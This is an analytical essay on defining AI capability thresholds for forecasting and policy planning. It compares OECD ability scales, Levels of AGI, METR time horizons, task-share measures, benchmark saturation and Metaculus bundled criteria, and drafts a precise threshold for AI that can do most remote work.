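The OECD's capability indicators rate AI separately on nine human abilities, each on a scale from 1 to 5. A group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the indicators, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. Level 1 covers problems that computer science has solved, such as finding information with Google Search. Level 5 means that AI matches every aspect of the human ability. In November 2024 the best systems scored 3 for language, creativity, vision, and a single category covering knowledge, learning and memory. They scored 2 for social interaction, problem solving, metacognition (judging one's own thinking), physical manipulation and robotic intelligence.

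The OECD chose abilities over tasks because a modern economy has thousands or tens of thousands of distinct work tasks, too many for a minister to follow. Human abilities also change very slowly, so the scales should stay useful after today's tests become too easy for AI. However, the evidence is uneven. Language and vision have been tested for decades, but social interaction and creativity have few tests, and their scores rely on expert judgement. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, which the OECD intends to fix.

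For a matrix, the bigger difficulty is combining nine scores into one row. The scores allow almost two million different profiles, so the planner needs a rule for turning a profile into a level. Suppose a future system scores 5 on everything except robotic intelligence, where it scores 2. If the lowest score sets the level, this system is at Level 2, the same as the AI of 2024, and if the average does, it is at 4.7. Neither describes the system well, because it equals humans at everything except working as a robot. A better row would be defined by the abilities that matter for the decision, for example "at least 4 on all seven non-physical scales".

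### Performance and generality

"Levels of AGI", the framework in Morris and colleagues' paper, is a table with two axes. Performance is how well a system does compared with people, and generality is whether it does so on one kind of task or on a wide range of them. The examples date from 2023:

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
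| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays Go | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None yet |

This matrix has no time axis, although it looks like a capability-by-timing matrix. A planner who wants dates has to use its levels for general systems as the rows and add columns for dates.

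Percentiles are easy to explain, and the framework accommodates many rival definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, near Virtuoso, and several others near Competent. They rate autonomy, meaning how much control people hand over, on a separate scale, so a system doesn't drop a capability level because its owner gives it little autonomy.

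In the sample grid, Level 1 is close to Competent and Level 2 is roughly Virtuoso. Level 3 has no exact equivalent, because "Superhuman" only requires AI to beat everyone by any margin, while Level 3 requires it to be far better than the best experts.

Critics have focused on what the framework leaves open. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that "narrow or general" is too crude a distinction. Their own *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) offers five grades of generality. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines whether a neutral judge could settle claims about AGI, finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail. It also finds no set procedure for revising the levels or the tests behind them, so revision is left to discretion.

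Burnell and colleagues, also writing for Google DeepMind, fill some of the gaps. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition, and propose giving people and AI the same private tests under the same conditions. A system's profile shows what percentage of the human sample it beats on each faculty. They say good tests are still missing for several of the ten.

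The 2026 paper also changes the comparison group to a cross-section of adults with at least a secondary education, whatever their skills. A system that beats half of those adults at reading a contract may still be worse than almost every lawyer. For any task that takes training, "the 50th percentile" is therefore a much lower bar in the 2026 paper than in the 2023 one, and a planner who combines the two has to say which percentile applies.

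### The share of work

Some thresholds are defined by how much human work AI could do. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink plans that assume AGI will arrive late once AI systems have substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. Percentages like this suit finance ministries, which already think in terms of jobs and wages.

Work has no natural unit, so the share of it that AI can do depends on how it is measured. In a hypothetical insurance office, AI can do eight of the ten kinds of task. The other two, negotiating with large clients and settling disputed claims, take up 60% of the staff's hours and 75% of the wage bill. AI can therefore do 80% of the office's work measured by kinds of task, 40% measured by hours, or 25% measured by pay.

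The total can also shift. If AI takes over the eight easier tasks, staff will spend all their time on the other two, and the share of human working hours that AI could replace will fall to zero without AI getting any worse. To avoid this, the threshold should refer to the work people did in a fixed year. It should also count what AI can do rather than what employers have handed over to it, which measures deployment.

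*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines its "Superhuman AI Researcher" level without percentages. AI reaches this level at roughly the point where an AI company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on automated ones than keep the world's best human team with no AI. This wording of a replacement threshold works well because it compares two whole workforces. Nobody has to list or weigh individual tasks, and a system that does 95% of the job but fails at something essential won't pass. However, no company will face exactly this choice, so judges would have to infer the answer. A company whose AI passes the test might still keep its researchers, because people and AI together could do better than either alone.

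### The time horizon

METR's time horizon, developed by Kwa and colleagues, is a continuous measure, so a planner can set a capability level at any point along it.

METR first collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and worked out how long each takes a skilled person. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing share-trading strategies takes 8 hours. Where possible, METR used the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts, and it estimated the rest. In the larger set of 228 tasks that it used later, 29% of the times are still an expert's estimate, according to Nguyen and Fithian.

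Next, they ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure.

In the last step they fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. Fitting finds the values of *h* and β that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

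The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. Take a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms):

| Length of task for a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

This model's 80% horizon is two hours, a fifth of its 50% horizon, which is in line with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. An employer who needs work to be right 95% of the time could trust this model only with tasks of twenty minutes or less. That figure is uncertain because measuring such high success rates requires far more tasks than METR had.

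A 50% horizon of ten hours means that the model completes, on average, half of the tasks that take people ten hours, not half of each task. Its chance of success needn't be 50% on every task, since it might reliably complete half of them and never complete the rest. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a task is for AI. AI fails at some simple spatial puzzles but quickly completes other work that would take people an extremely long time.

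The time horizon is useful because it puts very different tasks on one scale, in a unit everyone understands. The Epoch Capabilities Index, an alternative measure, combines many more tests, but its scores have no everyday meaning. A row labeled "80% success on software tasks that take an expert a week" is also far closer to a fully specified threshold than one labeled "human-level coding".

The time horizon covers only a limited kind of work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear goals or having to coordinate with others in real time. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. A week-long horizon on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about a week of ordinary office work.

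Long horizons are also hard to measure, because few tasks are long enough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. This measurement couldn't show whether the model had reached a matrix row set at 40 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the expanded task set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models could do almost all of it. METR added much longer tasks in November, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, still describe measurement as increasingly difficult.

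Time horizons also can't separate the highest rows of a matrix, though they can define the lower ones. Kwa and colleagues observe that an AI that can do everything a human expert can, at the chosen success rate, has an infinite time horizon. Levels 2 and 3 of the sample grid would both have more or less infinite time horizons.

### Nesting

The matrix depends on the levels being nested, meaning that reaching a higher level implies having reached all those below it. Without nesting, the ticks may not form a staircase, "the highest level reached by 2032" may not describe what AI can do, and a takeoff interval can be negative.

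AI systems could easily reach capability levels out of order. Suppose someone in 2020 had defined Level 1 as "does an ordinary office job" and Level 2 as "helps to prove a famous mathematical conjecture". This would have looked sensible, since far more people can do office work than advanced mathematics, but AI systems would have reached Level 2 first. In November 2026, as VentureBeat reported, they helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, while none of the six models that Epoch tested met its standard for an employee.

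To check for nesting, ask whether any system could pass the higher threshold and fail the lower one. The four kinds of ladder pass this check under different conditions:

| Ladder | When it is nested |
|---|---|
| One OECD scale | Always, because a score covers everything up to that level |
| All nine OECD scales together | If each row requires at least the previous row's score on every scale |
| Levels of AGI, general systems | If the tasks and the required share of them stay the same in every row |
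| Share of work | If the list of work and the way of counting it stay the same |
| Time horizon | If the task set and the success rate stay the same |

The nine OECD scales are the hardest to use for defining levels. Hobbs and colleagues describe two variants of their Progress Stalls scenario that differ in only two scores. AI as a Narrow Tool gets 3 for problem solving and 2 for metacognition, while Simple AI Agents gets 2 for problem solving and 3 for metacognition. Neither variant is higher than the other, so they can't be successive rows of one matrix.

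Rows defined by time horizons should all use the same success rate. Otherwise, a model could meet a higher row without meeting a lower one. Suppose the lower row is "80% success at 8 hours" and the upper row is "50% success at 40 hours". A model that just reaches the upper row has a 50% horizon of 40 hours. If its 80% horizon is a quarter as long, or 10 hours, it also meets the lower row. If its 80% horizon is a sixth as long, or just under 7 hours, it fails the lower row.

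A planner can make the levels nest by adding "and meets every lower level" to each definition. This is a sensible safeguard against odd cases, but it can hide an important scenario. If an AI system might transform biology while remaining hopeless at office work, the planner should give that scenario a separate row outside the ladder.

### A threshold for "most remote work"

"AI can do most remote work" is a popular milestone and a reasonable first version of Level 1. The table lists the choices that turn it into a threshold. Each choice has a defensible alternative, and the last column gives that alternative's likely effect on the arrival date.

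| | Choice | Alternative | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 pieces of work that people did entirely by computer or phone in 2025, drawn at random in proportion to hours worked | Draw in proportion to pay | Later, if better-paid work is harder for AI |
| Share | At least 272 of the 500 | At least 450 | Later |
| Physical tasks | None | Include the odd physical chore in remote jobs | Later |
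| Comparison group | Professionals with a year's experience of the occupation, new to the employer | People who have held that very post for a year | Later |
| Success rate | Four attempts in five | Three in five | Earlier |
| Cost and time | No more than the professional's pay and working time | Up to five times the pay | Earlier |
| Help | Same instructions, files and software for both; no human corrections; no AI for the professionals | Let the professionals use AI | Later |
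| Systems | One product for every task | The best product for each task | Earlier |
| Judges | Three experienced members of the occupation, who don't know which work is AI's | Use only tasks that a computer can mark | Earlier |

"Most" means more than half, but the threshold is 272 out of 500 rather than 251, because a system that can do slightly under half of all remote work could reach 251 by luck. At 272, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval is just above one half. Anyone who thinks "most" should mean 90% can add that as a higher row, and any system that meets it will also meet this one.

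A system that can only handle two-hour tasks might complete a month-long project if someone divides the project into small parts, checks each one and joins them up, but that person would be doing a large part of the job. Each of the 500 pieces of work should therefore be as large as a manager would normally hand over in one go, whether that takes an hour or a month.

The definition requires the professionals to be new to the employer because of METR's experience with its own code. The AI system will also be new to the employer, so the comparison is fair. A company deciding whether to replace its existing staff should instead compare the system with those staff, which is a much harder standard to meet.

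Written out in full, the threshold reads:

*Level 1 arrives on the first date when a single AI product passes at least 272 of 500 tasks, drawn at random, in proportion to hours worked, from the work people did entirely by computer or phone in 2025. Three professionals, each with a year's experience in the occupation but new to the employer, do each task without AI. The product makes five attempts with the same instructions, files and software, and no human corrects it. An attempt succeeds if it costs no more and takes no longer than the middle professional's work, and at least two of three expert judges, not knowing who did what, rate it at least as good as the middle professional's result. The product passes a task if four of its five attempts succeed.*

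Two judges can now agree on cases that they would have disagreed on before. A system that passes 300 tasks at three times the human cost has not reached the level. Three specialised products that pass 400 tasks between them have not reached it either. A product that internally sends tasks to several models has reached it if it passes 272, because the customer uses only one product.

Judges could still argue over the sample, for instance whether a job with one office day a month counts as remote. An independent body should settle such points and draw the tasks before any testing starts. It should also keep the tasks private, as Burnell and colleagues recommend, so developers can't train their systems on them.

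The full test would be expensive. If the average task takes ten hours, the professionals alone would need 15,000 hours, about six times what Kwa and colleagues used. Using 50 tasks would cut the cost to a tenth and make the pass mark 32, but a system that can do 60% of remote work would then often fail. Even if nobody runs the test, the wording is useful to forecasters because everyone who gives a date for Level 1 is predicting the same event.

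Level 2 can reuse most of this wording, with the tasks widened to all cognitive work, a higher pass mark, and the best experts in place of ordinary professionals. But if the cost limit is still "no more than the human's pay", the experts' higher pay might raise it from $50 an hour to $500, and a system that costs $200 an hour could pass Level 2 and fail Level 1. Setting the limit at the ordinary professional's pay for both levels prevents this.

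## How human-level thresholds mislead

Most published capability levels are a single sentence comparing AI with people. The Government Office for Science sums up AI in 2030 with three such sentences, one for each of its trajectories:

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| 2 | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, and beats them in some domains | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
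| 3 | Outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, by a wide margin in some domains | Take-Off |

Three things change from each trajectory to the next, so the trajectories don't form a single scale. The share of tasks goes from a minority to most to virtually all. The comparison group goes from humans in general to most humans to experts. The verb goes from "outperforms" to "matches" and back to "outperforms". A system that outperforms people at a tenth of cognitive tasks and equals them at the rest therefore fits both Trajectory 1 and Trajectory 2. A system that outperforms experts at 70% of tasks is well past Trajectory 2 but hasn't reached Trajectory 3.

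The fuller descriptions make the lowest level even harder to apply. In Trajectory 1, AI outperforms experts in software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and writes nearly all code, yet this has to count as a "minority" of tasks. Nobody could check whether it does, because the office's glossary describes cognitive tasks as a range of tasks that combine such things as memory, planning and reasoning, and gives no way to count them.

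The wording is too loose to give a row of a matrix an arrival date. This hardly matters in a workshop, because participants work from the full descriptions. Most other definitions built on "human level" have the same problems.

### Counting tasks

A hypothetical law firm divides a week's work into ten tasks:

| Area | Task | Hours | Pay per hour | Can AI do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Find past cases | 6 | $50 | Yes |
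| Research | Summarise documents | 8 | $50 | Yes |
| Administration | Book meetings | 3 | $50 | Yes |
| Administration | Send bills | 3 | $50 | Yes |
| Contracts | Draft contracts | 8 | $50 | Yes |
| Contracts | Negotiate contracts | 10 | $100 | No |
| Court cases | Prepare court papers | 8 | $50 | Yes |
| Court cases | Argue in court | 8 | $100 | No |
| Advice | Write up client meetings | 4 | $50 | Yes |
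| Advice | Advise clients | 12 | $100 | No |

AI can do seven of the ten tasks, or 70%. A partner who lists the work by area would count only five tasks. AI can complete research and administration without a lawyer but not the other three, so the figure drops to 40%. Weighting the tasks by hours or pay changes it again, as in the insurance office earlier:

| | Ten tasks | Five tasks |
|---|---|---|
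| Each task counts equally | 70% | 40% |
| Weighted by hours | 57% | 29% |
| Weighted by pay | 40% | 20% |

All six figures describe the same AI system on the same day. Two of them would count as "most" of the firm's work and four as "a minority".

Both lists are valid. The ten-task list measures how much AI could do if lawyers were available to take over the difficult parts, and the five-task list measures how much it could do alone. Someone worried about unemployment would naturally weight tasks by hours, while someone worried about income tax would weight them by pay. It is hard to think of a decision that depends only on the number of tasks, though phrases like "most cognitive tasks" suggest counting them that way.

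Two teams that agree on what AI can do today and how fast it is improving can still date the "most tasks" row years apart because they count or weight tasks differently. In the finished matrix, this looks like a disagreement about the pace of AI. Reorganizing the task list can also make the date jump. The best remedy is to settle the task list, the size of a task and the weights before anyone gives a date, then recalculate the share of tasks AI can do with a second set of weights. If both shares pass 50% in the same column, the choice between the two sets doesn't change the date. Otherwise, the row should show both dates.

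Percentages from tests can also mislead. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test on digital tasks from 44 occupations, in which expert graders judged the AI's work at least as good as a person's 47.6% of the time. This means that AI nearly matched people on the tasks in the test, not that it can do nearly half of the work in those occupations. The tasks were also precisely specified, whereas in most jobs part of the work is finding out what needs doing.

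### Which humans?

The Government Office for Science defines Trajectory 2 using three comparison groups. Its main text compares AI with "most humans", and its annex with "an average human". Both add that this AI can automate most of what a remote worker could do. An average adult is a low bar for any task that takes training, as with DeepMind's 2026 percentiles, but employers hire remote workers because they can do the work. The remote-worker comparison is therefore much more demanding than the other two, and AI would probably meet it later.

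How much later AI reaches expert level than typical-adult level depends on the field. No expert counts the mugs on a table much better than a typical adult, so for that task the two thresholds nearly coincide. In a science, people take a decade or more to get from one to the other, but AI can do it quickly. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI systems in 2023 scored only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions, which is probably about what a typical adult would score. By 2025 they were outperforming experts.

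AI has progressed even faster in mathematics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews a forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Yet that same autumn, no model Epoch AI tested met the organization's standard for an ordinary employee, so AI has passed the best experts at some tasks before matching the typical professional at others.

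When two rows of a matrix differ only in their comparison group, such as "typical adult" and "best expert", the takeoff interval between them partly measures how much people differ from one another. That interval might be two years in science, almost nothing in counting and unknown in negotiation, so a single figure for all cognitive tasks hides these differences.

The best comparison group for paid work is usually the people who do that work now, while for things everybody does, such as reading a sign, it is typical adults. If the gap between two groups varies widely by field, a planner can give the upper row a separate date for each field that matters to the decision. A health ministry, for example, could set a date for "best expert in biology".

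### Uneven capability

In November 2026, the month AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported how 18 AI models did on 544 questions that are easy for people. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Models from several companies failed both.

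To check that the questions were easy, the team gave each original question to four people, who had only pen and paper. It kept the questions that at least three of them answered correctly, usually in about a minute, and added three close variants of each.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and miscounting objects. Longer reasoning, which helps models greatly with mathematics, did little to improve their visual perception. Cutting the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low lowered its consistency score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses.

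The order of difficulty for models is nearly the reverse of the order for people. People made the most mistakes on mathematical and algorithmic questions and the fewest on visual ones, while models did the opposite. Across 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Logical deduction was the hardest type for people, and models almost always got it right. Kelly and colleagues caution that the two sets of scores come from different questions, all written to make models fail, so only the order of difficulty is comparable. A scale of capability levels depends on that order, so one that runs from tasks people find easy to tasks they find hard may have its levels in the wrong order for AI.

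A single number for overall capability hides this unevenness, as it hides the differences among the OECD's nine scales. Capability can also differ between countries. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI reasons much worse in languages with little written material to train on, so a level that AI has reached in English may be years away in some other languages.

Their OECD scenarios handle this better than most, by giving each scenario two variants with different strengths:

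| Scenario | Variants |
|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | AI as a Narrow Tool; Simple AI Agents |
| Progress Slows | Simple Robots; Socially-Limited AI |
| Progress Continues | Forgetful AI; Digital-Only AI |
| Progress Accelerates | AGI; Superintelligence |

Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI would share a row of a matrix, but they would cause different disruption. Forgetful AI, which can't retain what it learns, would struggle in a job that takes a year to master, such as managing a long-standing client. Digital-Only AI, which works well only on a computer, could do that job but not a plumber's. A ministry planning retraining courses would want office workers to learn a trade if AI were digital-only, but if AI were forgetful, the ministry might do better to help them move into office jobs that depend on experience with a particular organisation.

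The last pair, AGI and superintelligence, differ in level as well as in the mix of abilities. They correspond roughly to Levels 2 and 3 of the sample grid, so a planner should give them separate rows.

#### When the threshold is "all tasks"

A threshold that requires human-level performance at every task depends entirely on AI's weakest ability. If ability *i* reaches human level at date *Tᵢ*, then

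arrival date for "all tasks" = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Take five abilities with these hypothetical arrival dates:

| Ability | Human level reached |
|---|---|
| Writing and analysis | 2027 |
| Running a project | 2029 |
| Learning on the job | 2032 |
| Dealing with clients | 2034 |
| Skilled manual work | 2045 |

AI reaches human level at most of these abilities in 2032 and at all of them in 2045. If better robots arrived five years early, the date for all of them would move to 2040, even though nothing had changed for office workers. If AI learned to deal with clients five years early, in 2029, the date for all of them would still be 2045, though the change would matter greatly to anyone who works with clients.

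A government whose matrix had only an "all tasks" row would see empty cells until 2045. By then, AI would have been able to do most office work for over a decade, and the biggest effects on jobs might already be over. The AI Impacts definition of HLMI has this weakness because it covers every task. The Government Office for Science similarly advises policymakers not to fixate on AGI, partly because it has no agreed definition and partly because AI could transform society well before reaching it.

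Some people draw the opposite conclusion from uneven capability. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an argument that AGI is already here, since we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than today's models provide. No person is good at everything, so it seems unfair to require this of a machine.

This is a reasonable point about the word "intelligence", but it is less helpful for planning, because people have different weaknesses and can cover for one another, while copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Even models from different companies have many weaknesses in common, and an organisation can't fix those by adding a second AI system. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on four versions of one spatial question, and 15 failed the same version, though they made few mistakes on the other three.

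The simplest fix is to include the known exceptions in the row's description, as in "as good as most professionals at most remote work, except where the job depends on reading complicated images". If an exception matters to the decision, it should get its own row and date. "All tasks" can still be useful as the top row of the matrix, as long as nobody delays decisions until AI reaches that level.

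### Right once or right every time

A system that succeeds at a task once may fail at it tomorrow. Kelly and colleagues measured this by having each model answer every question six times. From these answers they calculated the chance that a model would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. Here are the results for seven of the 18 models:

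| Model | Right on a single try | Right all sixteen times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time. Small differences also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra in the first column and 29 points behind in the second. (A few of its failures were refusals to answer, which the team counted as errors.)

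If mistakes were pure chance, a model that is right 97% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Averaged across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it got right on some tries and wrong on others. An employer can learn which questions a model always gets wrong and give them to a person. Questions it gets wrong only sometimes are harder to manage, since a successful trial run doesn't show that the next run will succeed.

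Two facts limit what we can conclude from the 86%. First, the team kept only questions that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had got wrong, so models will make fewer mistakes on everyday questions of similar difficulty. Second, people did not take the same test. Each person answered a question once, and 90.8% of the answers to the questions in the final set were correct, which is below the single-try score of every model in the table. If human mistakes were pure chance, a person would get sixteen in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes surely also cluster, so the true figure must be higher, but it isn't clear that it would reach 86%.

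The results show that "human-level" can mean two different things even on very simple tasks, but they don't show that the best models are less reliable than people. If planners leave the meaning open in a matrix, AI reaches the human-level row long before anyone can use it unsupervised. Suppose a job has twenty steps, and AI gets each step right 97% of the time. If it can't notice and correct its own mistakes, it will finish the whole job correctly only 54% of the time. Companies would still employ people to check the work, even if a planner had marked the AI as human-level because of the 97%.

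A threshold can avoid this if it requires several successes in a row on varied versions of each task, and if people are held to the same standard. If a full test of people would cost too much, even a small one would show whether a 95% pass mark is human-level or superhuman.

### Bundled tests

Forecasters need questions that somebody can eventually settle, so they often define a level by a bundle of specific tests. The best-known bundles are on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asks for the date when a single system can do four things:

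- pass a Turing test, in which judges chat by text and try to tell the machine from a person, at the standard of an old competition called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- answer questions that depend on working out what a pronoun refers to, known as Winograd schemas;
- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after seeing fewer than ten SAT papers in training;
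- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

The Metaculus question *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a higher bar. Under the criteria quoted by Longterm Wiki, the system must pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges trying to unmask it. It must also show general robotic abilities by assembling a model car, and pass written tests of knowledge and programming.

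A bundle of criteria is met only when its last criterion is met, as with "all tasks", and it can be hard to tell in advance which one that will be. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four criteria for "weakly general AI", because it was the only one with an opponent. By February 2026, according to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick thought AI had met every criterion except the video game. If that is right, a forecast of "weakly general AI" is now mostly a forecast of when someone will get a general-purpose model to master *Montezuma's Revenge* under the stated conditions, and AI companies may have little reason to try.

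The forecasts have behaved as if something like this were happening:

| When | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Mid-2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| After 10 November 2026 | – | April 2030 |

AI improved rapidly between the first two rows, yet the date for the weaker milestone moved eight months later. In a matrix that used the two milestones as levels, the takeoff interval between them would have shrunk from five years and eight months to four years and eight months. Most of that change came from the delay to the weaker milestone, so it was hardly evidence of a faster takeoff. The date for general AI then moved almost three years closer in the second half of 2026.

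The bundles can also put levels in a strange order. In October 2025, Anthony's page linked to a forecast that superintelligent AI would follow weakly general AI by about 33 months. Adding this to the date for weakly general AI gives July 2030, three years before the forecast for general AI. The calculation is rough because it adds medians from different groups of forecasters, but the result makes some sense, since "general" AI has to be able to build a model car and a superintelligent system might not need a body.

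Even a single criterion in a bundle can be a poor measure of what matters. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* includes the objection that judges in an adversarial Turing test might find ways to spot an AI long after it had transformed the economy, while an AI that passed might have little economic effect, for example because of regulation or cost. A judge could spot an AI by asking for something that AI companies forbid their models to produce. The criteria also require a system to pass "reliably" but accept a single demonstration. Developers rarely publish their training data in enough detail for anyone to check how many SAT papers it contains.

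Bundles are useful for testing generality. The four tests are very different, and one system has to pass them all, so a specialised program for each wouldn't count. A system that can do four such different things can probably do many others. But requiring a system to pass every test causes problems.

A rule that allows some failures keeps most of the benefit of bundling tests. AGI Society describes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage with ten very different tasks, in which success at eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Failing at one video game wouldn't by itself keep a system from meeting that threshold. With an existing bundle, a planner should record a date for each part, because "three of four passed, only the video game left" is much more informative than an empty cell.

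### Worn-out benchmarks

A single benchmark score, such as "90% on test X", is a poor way to define a level in a matrix with a 2045 column, even though it seems to avoid this vagueness. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so almost any test available today will saturate before 2045.

A benchmark can also stop being useful before models reach the top score, if they learn to pass it without the ability it was meant to measure. The questions may leak into the training data, or developers may train their models on very similar ones. Suppose a level's test is to solve fifty classic logic puzzles. A model trained on the published answers will pass, but it may fail if someone changes a detail. Kelly and colleagues found this kind of mistake in 8% of wrong answers, where the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle, or accepted a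 false premise, instead of responding to the question's actual wording.

The way a test is run can affect a model's score as much as the test's content. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and it must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes from one move to the next. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions. The same model in the same month would therefore reach a row defined as "95% on ARC-AGI-3" with the second setup and fall far short of it with the first.

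The model also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, so it looks clearly human-level or better on this test. But ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and these games test only a few of those skills. AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating a top score as proof of AGI.

A saturated benchmark can still be informative, though. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas, but AI was solving important open problems within weeks of its 94% score. Todd also notes that AI has so far had no large effect on GDP or employment, so although the scores were a good guide to mathematical ability, they would have been a poor basis for predicting economic upheaval.

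When a benchmark in a matrix wears out, AI usually reaches that row suddenly, years ahead of the forecasts, and someone then quietly makes the definition harder. The recorded arrival date still refers to the old definition, so old forecasts can't be scored fairly. The planner can prevent this by naming the ability in the row and listing underneath the tests that currently count as evidence for it. Two or more independent tests are better than one, and at least one should use private questions written after the developers finished training the model. Sarma and colleagues suggest tests that add new questions every month or generate them on the spot. When a test wears out, the planner replaces it on the list and, where possible, runs the older models on the new one to check whether the recorded arrival date still holds.

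### Why keep human-level thresholds?

Despite these problems, comparisons with people are useful because they should outlast individual benchmarks. "As good as a working accountant" should still mean something in 2040, when ARC-AGI-3 will be forgotten. The Government Office for Science used such comparisons because it wanted scenarios that would still be relevant after several generations of models. It therefore concentrated on outcomes in 2030, including how far people would keep an advantage over AI at different cognitive tasks.

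Policymakers also understand these thresholds without training. A minister can imagine AI doing an accountant's work as well as an accountant, and can start asking sensible questions about tax or schools, which a score like "62.7% on a semi-private set of game environments" doesn't prompt.

The comparison is also close to the one employers make when they choose between hiring a person and paying for an AI system. It doesn't determine what happens to jobs. People can keep working even where AI is better, if there isn't enough computing power to run AI everywhere or if customers prefer a person. But it would be odd to forecast employment effects without asking whether AI can do the work as well as the people who do it now.

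The alternatives also rely on human comparisons. Time horizons use the time a task takes a person, and benchmark scores mean little without human results on the same questions. For example, people got about one in eleven of the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong on a single try, so a score of 86% is better than it looks.

Human-level thresholds are worth keeping if the short phrase serves only as a label. Each row of the matrix can have a label for ministers, a full threshold for the people who judge whether the level has been reached, and a list of exceptions for other readers. The exceptions deserve regular review, because any task still on the list when the level is reached is a reasonable first guess at what people will still be paid to do.

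## Defining the timing axis

Even a precisely defined capability level can have several dates. An AI company might build a system that reaches the level, release it a year later, and wait another decade for most employers to use it. Anyone who writes "2030" in the matrix has to say which of these events happens in 2030, and under what conditions.

### Which event gets the date

Here is an invented history of AI that can do most remote work:

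| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| A system succeeds inside a laboratory, at any cost | 2029 |
| The public can use it | 2030 |
| It costs less than the people who do the work | 2032 |
| Most large employers use it | 2038 |
| National statistics show large effects on jobs or productivity | 2042 |

The first, fourth and fifth rows correspond to the three stages from Sarma and colleagues: capability existence, operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. Release and cost fall between the first two stages.

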